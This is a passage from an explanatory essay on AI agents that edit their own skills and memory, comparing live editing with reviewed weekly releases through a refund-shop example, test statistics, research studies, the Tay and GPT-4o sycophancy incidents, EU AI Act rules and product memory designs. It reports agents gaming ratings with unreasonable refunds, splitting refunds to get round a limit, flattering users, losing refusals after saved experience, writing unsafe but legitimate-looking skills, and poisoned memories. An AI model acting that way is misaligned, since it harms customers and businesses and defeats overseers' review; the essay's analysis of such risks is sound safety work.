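The useful evidence about the splitting rule is disagreement between sessions. While the old skill stays in place, each session that gets the error "amount not accepted" has to improvise. Some split the refund, and others pass the customer to a human colleague, who asks a supervisor. A reviewer who sees both outcomes has a reason to ask which is right. Live editing soon removes this disagreement, because every later session follows the new rule.

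Shao and colleagues found that a single incident can change an agent's behaviour. They simulated 100 rounds of interaction between a service agent and its customers, and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. A reviewer with a week of records could have compared that rating with the ratings for ordinary requests.

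A release also gives the reviewer a fixed text to compare with the previous version, and neither changes during the review. If the agent edits its skill several times an hour, each diff compares two versions that may have existed for only a few minutes, and the reviewer may never see how the edits fit together.

Edits that work separately can also fail together. Suppose one new line tells the agent to take the region code from the address in the order record, and another tells it to replace that address with the recipient's if the order is a gift. Each line passes its own test. But with both in the skill, when the agent refunds a gift order to the buyer's card, it sends the recipient's region code and the refund fails. Testing version 12 as a whole can catch this if the test tasks include a gift order.

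### How useless edits pass a test

Suppose the shop tests edits on 40 refund tasks, and the agent succeeds at half of such tasks with the current skill. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a measured success rate. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ tasks, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.079,$$

or about 8 percentage points. A skill with a true rate of 50% will therefore often score 42% or 58%.

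Now suppose the release process drafts ten edits that make no difference to the agent's success, tests each one separately and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winning edit appears to gain about 12 points. This calculation also assumes that the shop knows the old skill's true success rate.

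Some acceptance rules, including SkillOpt's, require only that the score rises. On 40 tasks, such a rule accepts 44% of edits that leave the true success rate unchanged, 68% of edits that raise it by 5 points, and 21% of edits that lower it by 5 points.

If the shop tests ten useless edits separately, at least one is almost certain to pass. Testing all ten together as one candidate lowers that probability back to 44%, because there is only one test to pass by luck. However, the shop then can't tell which of the ten edits helped.

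A lucky score can also block later improvements. If the process keeps the winner's 62% as the score to beat, an edit that raises the true success rate from 50% to 55% has about a one in five chance of passing the next test.

Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in their trading benchmark when they let a skill updater choose from four candidates at each step instead of one. The best candidate improved, but the updater became worse at picking it. The resulting skills did slightly better on familiar episodes (by 0.19) and much worse under changed conditions (by 1.46). In a separate comparison, 9.3% of accepted updates improved performance on unseen episodes without an acceptance test, and 29.5% did with one, so most accepted updates still brought no improvement.

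### More tasks, paired runs and a fresh final test

The simplest remedy is a larger test, but halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks:

| Validation tasks | Standard error, in points | Apparent gain of the best of ten useless edits, in points | Runs needed to test ten edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.9 | 12.2 | 400 |
| 160 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 1,600 |
| 640 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6,400 |

The shop receives only 400 refund requests a week, so even if it used every request as a test task, it would need more than a week and a half to collect 640 tasks.

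The shop can reduce the error without running more tasks by testing the old and new skills on the same tasks, so that a difficult task counts equally against both. With separate sets of 40 tasks, the standard error of the difference between the skills is 11.2 points. It falls to 6.1 points if both skills run on the same 40 tasks and get different results on 15% of them. The best of ten useless edits then appears to gain 6.7 points instead of 12.2, provided that any two versions get different results on about 15% of the tasks.

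Even with pairing, small gains are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need about 460 paired tasks, or 920 runs. With separate tasks for each version, it would need about 3,100 runs. An agent may also get different results on the same task with the same skill. In *SEABench*, a safety test for agents that edit themselves, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) note that runs can diverge early and that small differences then compound. The shop may therefore have to repeat each task several times.

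Larger tests and pairing reduce the bias from picking a winner, but only fresh tasks, which played no part in the choice, remove it. The shop runs the winning edit once on 40 of them. A useless edit scores 50% on average, though any single result varies by about 8 points. Forty tasks a week is a tenth of the shop's refunds, and someone has to establish the right outcome for each. If the shop rewrites an edit after a poor final score, it needs new tasks to test the new version without bias.

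Even a perfect test score is weak evidence against rare failures. If an edit causes one wrong refund in every 100, a test of 40 tasks will miss the problem 67% of the time. When all 40 tasks go well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, at a 95% confidence level, which would mean up to 29 wrong refunds a week. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 tasks without a failure.

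### What a task score leaves out

More tasks don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds, and kept the version that scored best on programming problems. That version produced three solutions independently and then selected one. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step favored detailed solutions, and for malicious requests, the more detailed solution could also be more dangerous. A reviewer reading the new workflow would have seen an ordinary way to improve accuracy.

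Saved experience had a similar effect. After another coding agent in the same study saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary software problems, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat these memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%.

Collecting the experience in advance doesn't prevent this decline. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a memory that the agent built beforehand and then left unchanged with one that it updated as it worked. All the experience came from harmless tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the agents carried out on BrowserART, a safety test for agents that use a web browser.

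| Model | No saved experience | Memory built beforehand | Memory updated during work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 50 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 23 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 61 | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 53 | 51 |

The two memories used different methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of timing, but neither design protected the agent. Longer prompts didn't cause the decline. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful requests, almost the same as before they added any experience. They attribute the decline to the content of the memories, which showed the agent how to complete tasks but never when to refuse. Adding more entries made the problem worse even though each one was harmless, so a reviewer who approved them one by one could miss it. Adding examples of refusals helped,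 but the agent then also refused some harmless requests.

Das and colleagues looked for such failures in a simulated personal assistant. After the agent had edited its instructions, memory or tools, it completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for an unedited copy. It also broke a safety rule in 43.9% of the tests, while the unedited copy never did. The researchers had revised the tasks to find this contrast, so these figures don't show how often it happens in normal use. Over all the task wordings they tried, the edited agent failed 32% of the time and the unedited one 24%. In one case, the agent wrote a tool that hid personal details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. A release test that counted completed tasks would have favoured many of these edits.

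*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports the same decline in safety for changes to models, memory, tools and workflows. Nearly all the evidence comes from text and code. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* that poisoned experience can also enter batch-by-batch learning.

### Tay and the GPT-4o update

Two well-known chatbot failures resemble the two designs. One was Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), Tay was supposed to become smarter the more people talked to it. Within hours, it was repeating users' offensive statements and then producing its own. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed a coordinated effort by some users.

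Peter Lee, then Microsoft's head of research, said that the team had stress-tested the chatbot Tay before launch, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for Tay chatbot's offensive tweets*. But tests before launch can't cover what a chatbot will learn from its users afterwards. Lee made a similar point in a statement quoted in Business Insider's *Microsoft says it faces 'difficult' challenges in AI design*, saying that the company could not "fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes".

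OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 went through a much fuller review. The update changed the model's weights rather than a skill file, so it serves here only as a comparison for batched review. OpenAI had tested several changes separately, combined them in one model and evaluated the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automatic evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It launched the update because of the positive user results.

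The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was too eager to please, even when users expressed anger or considered impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

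OpenAI initially said that each change had looked beneficial but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change rewarded responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI tested the combined model, but the test relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had helped cause the problem.

Both companies tested their systems before launch. Microsoft ran its tests before the learning that caused the damage. OpenAI tested the finished update, and some of its staff noticed a problem, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

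### What is a person's approval worth?

Human review can miss most harmful edits. A supervisor who has approved thirty good edits in a row has little reason to read the next one closely, and may approve it without opening the diff. Suppose the shop's supervisor opens half of the diffs and recognises 40% of the harmful edits among them. Review then catches only 20% of harmful edits, too few to justify a week's wait under the break-even rule unless those edits are very damaging or stay in use for a long time. Approval may also keep harmful edits in use for longer, because a bookkeeper who knows that a supervisor approved the skill may assume that the pairs of payments are correct and not report them.

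Even careful reviewers may miss unsafe steps that look legitimate. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, the researchers planted malicious tasks among an agent's ordinary work and let it write skills from both. A model then rated how legitimate the unsafe steps in those skills would look to a reviewer, from 1 to 5. For the agent OpenClaw with two learning methods and no safeguards, the average was 3.9. A reviewer who notices something may also be unable to explain it well enough to stop a release, as happened at OpenAI.

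Review is still useful, despite these good reasons to distrust a sign-off. OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem that did not show up in the measurements, and the company has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when the measurements look good. Review before release lets testers object before users are affected, whereas an unreviewed live edit gives them no such chance.

Reviewers can also add a permanent test for a past failure. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy to its release evaluations. The shop could add a €900 refund to its test tasks, with a transfer to a supervisor as the only correct outcome, and reject any version that fails that test. This would catch most forms of the splitting rule even if the supervisor never opened the diff.

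Programs can do part of the review. *Practice Makes Unsafe* describes one that checks each new skill, deletes or narrows passages it flags as unsafe, and later retires skills that have led to harm. With this program, the share of harmless tasks in a new session that ended in harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but task completion in that session also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler variant kept completion at 52.0%, with harm at 5.3%. The agents updated their skills after every three tasks, so this kind of safety check doesn't require a weekly release.

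The shop could also measure what share of harmful edits its supervisor catches. Each Friday, the release program could insert two edits known to be harmful into the diff, record whether the supervisor rejects them, and remove them before the new version goes into use. After ten weeks, the shop could use the 20 planted edits to estimate the supervisor's catch rate to within about 11 points. That is enough to distinguish a supervisor who catches 80% of harmful edits from one who catches 20%, but it may not be enough to show whether the rate is above the 38% needed to justify a week's wait in the break-even example with costly edits.

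## Can a past action be reproduced, and who answers for it?

A company can recreate the conditions of a past action if it kept everything the agent read and every setting it ran with. A second run will then usually resemble the first, but may not match every step. Batched release makes the record simpler, because one version number covers the skills and instructions of every agent that uses the release. It is less clear who answers for an edit that an agent wrote itself. European law has rules for systems that keep learning after sale, but commentators disagree on how those rules apply to agents.

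### What someone needs to rerun a task

On Wednesday at 14:20, the shop's agent sent a customer two refunds of €400, and the bookkeeper wants to know why. To give the same agent the same request again, somebody needs all of the following:

| What to record | With weekly releases | With live editing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and skills | The release number | The text that this session read |
| Memory | The entries this session read, unless the release includes memory | The entries this session read |
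| Exact versions of the model and tools | One entry per release, if the release fixes them | An entry for each session |
| Sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words | One entry per release, if the release fixes them | An entry for each session |
| The request, the date and what each tool returned | An entry for each session | An entry for each session |

The first row matters most when a company runs many agents. Suppose the shop belongs to a chain of 50 shops, each with its own copy of the agent. With weekly releases, the chain uses 52 versions of its skills and instructions in a year. The bookkeeper finds "version 11" in Wednesday's record and opens that text, which every other shop in the chain also used that week. If each copy instead edits its refund skill four times a week, the chain produces 10,400 texts in a year, and the bookkeeper has to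 find the one that the shop's agent was using on Wednesday at 14:20. The time of the last edit may not identify it. In Hermes, a session that opened the skill before an edit keeps working from the old text, so the record has to show what the session read, not just what was in the folder.

Keeping such a record takes little storage. Whenever a session opens a skill, the program can log a hash of the text and store each distinct text once. At about 8 kilobytes per skill, 10,400 versions take up 83 megabytes. Reproducibility is therefore possible with live editing, provided the product saves the right things. Hermes applies an edit even when its ledger fails to record it, and OpenClaw limits how much history it stores.

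A release number may also fail to identify the exact system that took an action. The refund service changed over the weekend while version 11 stayed the same, so "version 11" refers to the system both before and after that change. The chain can reduce this problem by listing the model and tool versions in each release, but it may not control when an outside provider changes them.

Explaining an action can take more than rerunning it. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically contain inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that these aren't enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what. The bookkeeper could rerun the split refund perfectly and still not know whether a supervisor had seen the new rule and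 assumed that somebody else had approved it.

### Why a rerun can come out differently

A replay program can avoid paying the customer again by returning the recorded tool results instead of calling the live service. This works as long as the agent makes the same calls. If the agent now requests the customer's purchase history, which it didn't do on Wednesday, the record contains no result to return.

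The model's output may also differ on a rerun. Most agents pick each word partly at random. An engineer can make the model always take the most likely word, but this doesn't guarantee the same output, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Model providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs.

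Small differences add up over a long task. If each step of a rerun has a 98% chance of matching the original, a four-step refund matches completely 92% of the time, but a 50-step task does so only 36% of the time.

The original trajectory already shows what the agent did, so a rerun is mainly useful for testing why. The shop can learn more from many reruns than from one exact copy. Suppose it runs Wednesday's request 20 times with the skill as it stood and 20 times without the splitting rule. If the agent splits the refund 19 times with the rule and three times without it, the rule probably caused Wednesday's payments.

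### A test result describes the version tested

A safety test or benchmark score applies to the agent with the text it had during the test. A live-editing agent begins to differ from that version with its first edit. For example, after the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested had saved experience from ordinary work, anyone relying on its original refusal rate would have badly overestimated its safety.

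The chain could repeat its safety test after every edit, but this takes many more runs than testing a shared release. If the test has 300 tasks, one weekly release for all 50 shops needs 300 runs. If each shop instead has its own agent that makes four edits a week, testing every edit takes 60,000 runs a week. Testing each agent once a week takes 15,000 runs, but leaves several edits in use for days before they are tested.

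This also affects what a vendor can promise. The EU AI Act, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 15*, requires providers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. For a live-editing agent, a single accuracy figure would describe only the skills it had when it shipped. The vendor could instead promise a minimum accuracy, but would need a way to detect and undo edits that take the agent below that minimum.

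A fixed release can also stop performing as it did in testing. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a hospital with four linked AI systems. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and a later one uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system may now receive estimates outside the range it was tested on and perform worse, even though nobody has changed it.

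### When the EU's high-risk duties begin

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Refunds at an online shop aren't on the list, so the refund agent probably falls outside these duties. But suppose the chain also has an agent that ranks job applicants, which is a listed use. The agent notices that store managers more often invite applicants who live nearby, and adds a line to its ranking skill that gives those applicants extra points. The line could put people from some districts or ethnic groups at a disadvantage.

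The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties. For Annex III uses, such as hiring, the requirements on logging and robustness and the rules on who counts as a provider now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

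Systems already in use on the new dates come under the Act only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The provision leaves open whether a system's edits to itself count as design changes. If the chain starts using its hiring agent in November 2027 and the agent rewrites its ranking skill two months later, lawyers could argue that the Act now covers the agent or that it doesn't.

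### Is a skill edit a substantial modification?

Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market or into service, it must check the system against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in this assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The line about nearby applicants could affect compliance by making the ranking less accurate or less fair for some groups. If the agent began ranking current employees for promotion, its purpose would change. CERRE concludes that a retailer would probably be making a substantial modification if it adapted a hiring system for promotions and added video analysis.

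The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same company continues to use the system. For hiring and most other Annex III uses, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body. CERRE adds that, under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company needn't repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect.

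Batched release gives the chain time to check on Thursday whether the week's edits amount to a substantial modification, and to assess the new version before it goes into use. Under live editing, the agent starts using a new line to rank applicants before anyone has checked whether the edit is a substantial modification.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Recital 128, which explains the rule, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A skill edit seems to fit that description even though the model's weights stay fixed.

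Live editing is partly meant to let the agent write rules nobody thought of, so it is hard to say how such an edit can be "pre-determined". Under a strict reading, the provider would have to describe each change in advance, which would exclude most self-edits. CERRE's looser interpretation allows performance to change in response to users or the environment, if the provider anticipated and assessed such changes and they stay within the limits of its risk assessment.

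On that reading, the chain's vendor could document that the agent may change how it collects and formats applications but never the criteria for ranking them. This would allow an edit that adapts to a new application form, but not the line about nearby applicants. Documentation alone doesn't enforce this limit, so a program would have to block edits that cross it. Predetermined change plans in medical regulation are a precedent, but Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds the requirements for devices that keep learning unclear.

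Many small edits can also add up. If each of 20 edits lowers one group's chance of an interview by half a percentage point, the total drop is ten points, although no single edit looks serious. CERRE suggests that regulators consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to companies' work. To detect gradual change, the chain would have to compare the current skill with the version it originally assessed, because last week's version may already contain most of the change.

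CERRE also recommends that routine updates generally stay outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series of papers, and such companies would benefit from lighter rules. But CERRE says its research is independent and that the companies aren't responsible for its contents. A good argument for the recommendation is that a company that needs a new assessment for every small correction may leave known errors in place.

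Changes to a model's weights have a clearer threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a rule of thumb that a company may become the provider of a new model if its modification of a general-purpose model takes a third of the computing power used to train the original. Skill edits involve no training, so this measure can't distinguish a spelling correction from a new rule for rejecting applicants. CERRE wants the Commission to add examples and, where possible, numerical thresholds to its guidance on AI systems. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

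### Logs and feedback loops

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. If an agent edits its own skills, it is hard to see how logs could do this without recording the edits. But these two purposes don't settle how much detail to keep, and an entry that reads "skill updated" would be of little use to someone investigating the ranking of applicants.

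Companies that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's draft compliance guide, *Record-Keeping*. An applicant may complain later, so a company that wants to explain old decisions has reason to keep the skill versions longer.

Article 15(4) also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such loops can change the data a system receives so that it no longer resembles the data used in testing. Suppose the hiring agent gives nearby applicants extra points, so managers see and invite mostly nearby applicants. The agent's records will then seem to confirm the rule. A weekly batch doesn't break this loop if its evidence comes from the same records. To break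 it, the chain would need to show managers some applicants ranked without the rule.

### Who becomes the provider?

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, usually the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. The deployer, usually the organisation that uses it, has fewer. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

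- puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- makes a substantial modification, after which the system is still high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The Omnibus adds breaches of these duties to the violations that can lead to fines.

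These rules assume somebody made the change. An agent that adds the line about nearby applicants uses an editing function built by the vendor and evidence from a store manager's choices, and the chain may have left approval switched off. Article 25 has no rule for choosing among the three. The chain arguably modified the system, because it decided to let the agent edit without approval. But if the vendor designed the agent to edit itself and switched this on by default, it is odd to attribute the modification to somebody else. The manager has the weakest connection, having only invited applicants, perhaps without knowing the agent would learn from it.

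Commentators already disagree about simpler cases. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a post on the law blog Data Protection Report, says substantial modification is generally not an option for off-the-shelf tools with a specific function. CERRE takes the possibility seriously even for a purchased hiring system, asking whether changing the scoring weights on the vendor's own settings page could be enough. If changing a setting can count as substantial modification, a self-edit that changes the ranking criteria presumably can too.

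The problem is different if the chain gives all its employees a general-purpose office assistant. Staff in the hiring department ask it to compare a few CVs, and the assistant saves a skill called "rank-applicants" for next time. Data Protection Report says a company can become a provider by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, but in this case nobody set out to create an agent for hiring.

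According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a system as high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose matches one of the listed uses. The drafts also treat linked agents as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so the chain couldn't avoid the rules by dividing the ranking among several agents. But a purpose that emerges from an agent's own behaviour is still hard to classify. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to such agents and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the provider and the company that uses the agent.

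Batched review could make it clearer who is responsible, but it could also add to the chain's legal obligations. If an employee reads "rank-applicants" in Friday's diff and approves it, the chain has arguably chosen to use the assistant for hiring and become its provider. Without a review, the chain could say it never made that choice. The Commission has a reason to settle this point in its guidelines, because a rule shouldn't reward companies for not reviewing changes.

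The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components must agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. Free and open-source tools and components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. So a company that builds a hiring system with an open-source agent such as Hermes may get no promise of help from the agent's developer.

### Liability for damage

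People who suffer damage can rely on a separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853). It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from a defect, even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent. It covers products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date. Earlier products generally stay under the 1985 rules. However, the new directive's recitals treat a product that changes substantially through continuous learning as newly on the market when the change happens. An agent sold in November 2026 might come under the new rules after a large enough self-edit in 2027.

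The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but only for individuals. The shop couldn't use it to recover money from the split refunds, because the loss is purely financial and falls on a business. The shop would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

Suppose instead that a company sells a home agent with live editing switched on. The agent learns to turn off the heating in empty rooms. In January the family goes on holiday, the agent turns off all the heating, and a pipe freezes and bursts. A court deciding whether the agent was defective must consider the effect of the agent's ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer might reply that the agent had no such rule when it left the factory. That defence normally protects manufacturers, but it fails if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's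 control.

Lawyers could still argue about whether a self-edit on a customer's device is within the manufacturer's control. The directive's definition of control includes third-party changes that the manufacturer authorises or consents to, but an agent isn't a third party in the usual legal sense. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which supports the family's case. A court may reduce the compensation if the family was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a frost warning.

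Old skill versions can affect the outcome of such a case. Once the family has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The order covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, but deleting old versions may not protect the manufacturer. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the family shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut that presumption, which will be hard if it no longer has the text that the agent was following in January.

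## Which design do current agent products use?

Most agent products combine the two designs. The agent edits notes about one user or project live, while instructions that a whole team shares go through the team's ordinary review. GitHub Copilot's agents, however, can save facts that reach everyone on a project without a team review, and Gemini CLI asks the user to approve even personal notes.

Four of the products in the table help people write software: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot. GitHub is the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and review code. Claude Managed Agents works for any kind of task, so the refund shop could build its support agent on it. Hermes Agent and dreams appear again for comparison. A repository is a project's folder of files and their change history. The table gives the documentation's dates because vendors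 change these settings often.

| Product and date of documentation | What the agent may change | When the change takes effect | Default | Who approves it | Who receives it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto memory (November 2026) | Its own notes on the user and the project | At once in the file; later sessions load it | On in local sessions | Nobody | Sessions on the same project and computer | Edit or delete the file |
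| Claude Managed Agents, memory stores (November 2026) | Any memory in a writable store | At once, for all sessions that share the store | Writable | Nobody, unless the developer builds a review step | Every session with that store | Write an earlier version back |
| Dreams (November 2026) | A separate, reorganised memory store | When the developer attaches it to a session | Runs when a developer starts it | The developer | Sessions with the new store | Return to the original store |
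| Codex, memories (May 2026) | Its own notes from past sessions | After a session has been idle for some hours | Off | Nobody | The user's later sessions on that computer | Stop a session from using memories |
| GitHub Copilot, repository facts (June and November 2026) | Facts about the code and its conventions | In later sessions, if the cited code still supports the fact | On for individual plans; organisations must allow it | At most the person at work, through a permission prompt | Everyone who uses Copilot Memory in the repository | A repository owner deletes the fact |
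| GitHub Copilot, user preferences (June and November 2026) | Notes on how one person likes to work | In that person's later sessions | Same as above | At most that person | That person only | The person deletes the preference |
| Gemini CLI, Auto Memory (August 2026) | Proposed skills, skill changes and memory changes | When the user accepts the proposal | Off, as an experimental feature | The user | The user's own sessions | Discard the proposal before it takes effect |
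| Hermes Agent, skills (undated) | Any skill | The next time a session opens the skill | On, without approval | The user, if approval is switched on | All sessions that read the skill folder | Reverse the edit with one command |

### Claude Code's notes and the team's instructions

In Claude Code, people write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the agent keeps its own notes in a separate folder. According to Anthropic, it keeps four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections and approaches that the user has confirmed, project decisions that don't appear in the code, and places to look things up, such as a dashboard. The agent skips anything it could work out from the code, including past debugging fixes, and in many sessions it saves nothing.

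The agent writes the notes while it works, and the user sees a message such as "Saved 2 memories". Each later session on the same repository starts by loading an index of the notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and the agent opens the detailed notes when it needs them. The notes stay on one computer. If one is wrong, the user edits or deletes the file. Anthropic describes no version history for these notes, so restoring an earlier wording presumably requires a backup.

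The project's CLAUDE.md reaches colleagues through version control, the system programmers use to track and share changes to files. The agent can edit this file too, if the user asks. The edit is live in the user's own copy, but colleagues receive it as a release when the user shares it, usually in a pull request. An organisation can also install a CLAUDE.md on all its computers, and individual developers can't exclude that file from their sessions.

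One Claude Code command resembles a small batched release. It checks the instruction files, rules and skills for outdated or contradictory passages and lists proposed edits, which the agent applies only if the user asks. Anthropic describes no test of these edits on sample tasks, so the user has to judge them by reading them.

### Codex takes notes after the work is over

OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar division, except that the agent's notes are off by default and are written later. If the user turns them on, a background process waits until a session has been idle for a while, then extracts what seems useful and merges it into the user's memory files. The notes cover preferences, project conventions, recurring workflows and known pitfalls. Mem0, a company that makes memory software for agents, says the default idle time is six hours.

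If the shop's support agent followed this timetable, the session that solved the region-code problem would go idle at 9:05 on Monday. The note could not appear before 15:05, and by then about 60 more requests would have started from the broken skill.

OpenAI uses the six-hour wait to avoid summarising work that is still in progress, and nobody tests or approves the notes before the next session reads them. Codex therefore delays changes somewhat, as a batched release does, but accepts them automatically, as live editing does. A user can stop a single session from reading old notes or from supplying new ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *示例配置*, a Chinese edition of the sample configuration, still listed memories as a feature with its own switch.

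OpenAI advises teams to keep required rules in AGENTS.md, an instruction file stored with the code, or in other documents under version control. According to Mem0, Codex cannot edit AGENTS.md on its own. OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, from March 2026, describes two ways to make a skill. The user can write it by hand or use a built-in helper that asks what the skill should do and when it should start. Codex detects new or changed skills automatically. It can also write a skill from a demonstration that the user records. OpenAI suggests packaging skills as a plugin to distribute them to a team.

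OpenAI's *Customization* presents instructions, memories and skills as separate layers, but these may overlap in practice. Vaughan's *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive* (2026) lists a folder for learned procedures inside the memory directory, and a note about a "recurring workflow" may give the agent much the same instructions as a skill.

Since August 2026, users of the ChatGPT desktop app for the Mac have also been able to let it collect material for notes from outside their Codex sessions. According to *Computer History and the Ambient Memory Pipeline* (Vaughan, 2026), the app records clicks, typing and switches between programs in the applications and websites that the user permits. It keeps the raw records for up to 48 hours. A short Codex session condenses them into memory files that later Codex sessions can read, without asking the user to approve each note. If the records show a repeated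 workflow, the app may suggest turning it into a skill, but Codex writes the skill only if the user asks for it.

According to 9to5Mac, the feature, called Computer History, is opt-in, and in companies an administrator must allow it first. Vaughan warns that hostile text on a website could end up in a memory file and then in a later session. Codex has a setting that stops sessions with web searches or outside tools from producing memories, which would prevent one way this could happen, but the setting is off in the sample configuration.

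### Managed Agents and the store that the agent can't edit

In Claude Managed Agents, a developer can let the agent edit one set of notes live and prevent it from changing another. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the developer can attach up to eight memory stores when a session begins, each of which appears to the agent as a folder, and makes each one either writable or read-only. The file system rejects every write to a read-only store, which is stronger than an instruction not to edit because it works even if the model tries to write.

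In each session, the refund shop could use a read-only memory store for the company's refund rules and a writable one for the individual customer. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives a similar example. If a customer asked for store credit, the agent could note that in her memory store and use the note in her next session. On Tuesday, the agent would be unable to add the splitting rule to the company's memory store. It could still save the rule in the memory store of the customer with the €900 order, where it would affect only her refunds.

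The same barrier also blocks Monday's correct edit. The agent can't add the region code to the company store, and a copy in one customer's store doesn't help other customers, so they don't get the fix until an employee adds it to the company store.

The shop could add a third store where every session leaves proposals for the employee to read on Friday, but the session record is a safer source of proposals. The platform already keeps this record, which contains every tool call and result. Sessions that can write to a third store can also read it, so they could follow each other's proposals immediately, including the splitting rule. The developer could add an instruction to ignore the proposals, but nothing would enforce it.

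All this depends on the developer choosing the stricter setting, because stores are writable by default. If the shop attached one writable store to all its sessions, the agent could save the splitting rule while serving one customer, and every other customer's session could read it immediately. Anthropic describes no approval step for these writes, though developers can build one on top of the service.

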